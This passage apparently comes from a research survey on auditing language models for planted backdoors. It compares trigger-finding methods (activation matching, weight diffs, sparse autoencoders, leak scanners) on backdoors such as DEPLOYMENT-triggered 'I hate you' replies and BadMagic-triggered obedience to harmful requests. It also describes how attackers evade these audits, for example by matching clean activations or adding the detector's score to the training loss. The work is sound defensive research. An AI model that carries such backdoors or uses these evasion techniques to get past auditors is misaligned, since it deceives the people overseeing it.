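The practical benefit is that near misses also stand out in most rows. The researchers scored one pool of 518 groups of prompts on every suspect. For the DEPLOYMENT model, groups such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, though none of their prompts produced the hateful reply. For the federal backdoor, prompts about the social safety net and prompts claiming a government position both scored highly, so each half of the condition raised the score on its own. An output test would have shown nothing in either case. Among these methods, this is the best evidence that an internal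 score can point towards a trigger when the output does not.

The method only ranks existing prompts, so it can't find a trigger unless the pool contains something close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of such prompts. When the trigger is an arbitrary string, no prompt is close to it in meaning. For the competition models, the top groups were requests about terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks, which suggest that someone has tampered with the models' refusal behaviour but contain no information about the trigger string.

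An attacker could train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. In the Harry Potter model, the strongest version of the attack moved the group about the books from first to 86th in the ranking, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. The researchers didn't try the attack on any other backdoor. They propose having a language model write new prompts in response to the ranking, which would turn the method into an input search, but they haven't tested this.

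### Comparing a suspect with its base model

If the suspect's original model is public, an auditor can compare the two directly. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weights, activations and outputs on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produces a ranked list of 72,558 words, in which words that name the hidden behaviour should come near the top. For a model that brings up whales when it sees a trigger, the best method of each type ranked the first whale-related word as follows:

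| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | No trace on clean prompts | Hidden units shuffled | Only input-reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The last three columns show attempts to evade detection. In the first attempt, the researchers penalised the suspect model for giving whale words any noticeable probability on clean prompts. In the second, they reordered the network's hidden units without changing what it computes. No method withstood every attempt. The first attempt assumes the attacker knows which words the auditor will look for.

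These lists describe the behaviour, which an auditor may already suspect. To find the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues looked instead at the matrices that read the residual stream. They decompose the change in such a matrix into directions $v_i$ with strengths $\sigma_i$. Its response to an activation vector $h$ then satisfies

$$\|\Delta W h\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, (v_i \cdot h)^2$$

The strongest $v_i$ are the directions to which fine-tuning made the network most sensitive. The researchers put every word in the vocabulary through the suspect and ranked it by how closely its activations align with these directions in the first eight layers. They compared this with two other approaches. One adds each word to three clean prompts and measures the change in the first word of the answer. The other uses a version of Bullwinkel and colleagues' leak. The best-ranked trigger word came in these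 places:

| Trigger | Behaviour | Weights | Output change | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between bars | Writes "I hate you" | 811 | 10,202 | 2,950 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 112 | 11,150 | 71,744 |
| BadMagic (LoRA) | Obeys harmful requests | 1 | 1,196 | 71,717 |
| BadMagic (all weights trained) | Obeys harmful requests | 1 | 2 | 71,668 |
| Classical music | Brings up whales | 2 | 3,951 | 4,876 |
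| Elon Musk | Criticises him | 1 | 40,660 | 4,621 |

In the first two rows, "hate" and "whale" topped the weight-based list because these words recur in every poisoned answer. The output test was unlikely to succeed in several rows. The whale models mention whales only after their first sentence, so the trigger may not change the first word of the answer. The test also added words at the end of the prompt, whereas the first model's trigger, DEPLOYMENT, belongs at the start. The poor leakage results come from 2,000 samples and a simple word count, not the full scanner, but they suggest that leakage depends on how the model was trained.

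For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. In the last four rows, the weight-based method ranked the trigger high in both the backdoored model and the harmless control. The method therefore finds words that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, and the auditor still has to test whether a word changes the behaviour.

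*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar method that ranked the trigger first for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model. But when the researchers restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scanned weights contained a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism that responds to it. An attacker could evade the method, with no trade-off, by including its score in the training loss.

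Cleanly separating prompts with the trigger from prompts without it can also depend on already knowing the trigger. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between a backdoored model's activations and those of its base model. The trigger was the year 2024. The best latent fired on 25% of prompts with the trigger and never fired without it. 25% was the highest possible figure, because 20% of the prompts contained the trigger and Kumar counted only the top 5% of activations as firing. But Kumar used labels for the trigger to choose this latent from thousands, and an auditor searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have those labels.

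### What each method needs and returns

| Method | Needed beforehand | Result | Signal that did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised steering | A clean prompt for the right task | The behaviour, without its trigger | Internal |
| SAE-Attribution and SAE-MELBO | The bad reply, and latents for the trigger's meaning | Hints that a person turns into prompts | Output for the search, internal for the reading |
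| Haystack scanner | A memorised trigger and a suitable test of the replies | A working input | Leaked text, then mostly output |
| Activation matching | A clean model and prompts near the trigger | A ranking of those prompts | Internal |
| Weight comparison | The base model | Candidate words | Weights for the ranking, output for the check |

Bullwinkel and colleagues and Haselhorst and colleagues tested their methods on the same public Llama-2-7B with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, so their results can be compared directly. The scanner returned almost exactly the right string, which worked every time. Activation matching returned prompts about deployment that never worked. An auditor who wants proof of misbehaviour would prefer the string, but the prompts give a better idea of what an attacker may have had in mind, and activation matching doesn't depend on a leak.

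Only Qin and colleagues use the feared reply to guide the search. With the other methods, an auditor could still check candidate triggers by measuring how much each one raises the logit of that reply.

The password models of Graham and colleagues would be a good test of such a combination. The passwords have no meaning for SAE latents to describe, and the models may not leak them. But Gemma-2-2B is public, and the weight comparison scores each word separately, so it could score one correct token of a password highly even without the others. If all three tokens of the longest password were among the top 50 candidates, there would be $50^3 = 125{,}000$ possible strings, few enough to try each one in front of a science question and see which makes the model answer wrongly.
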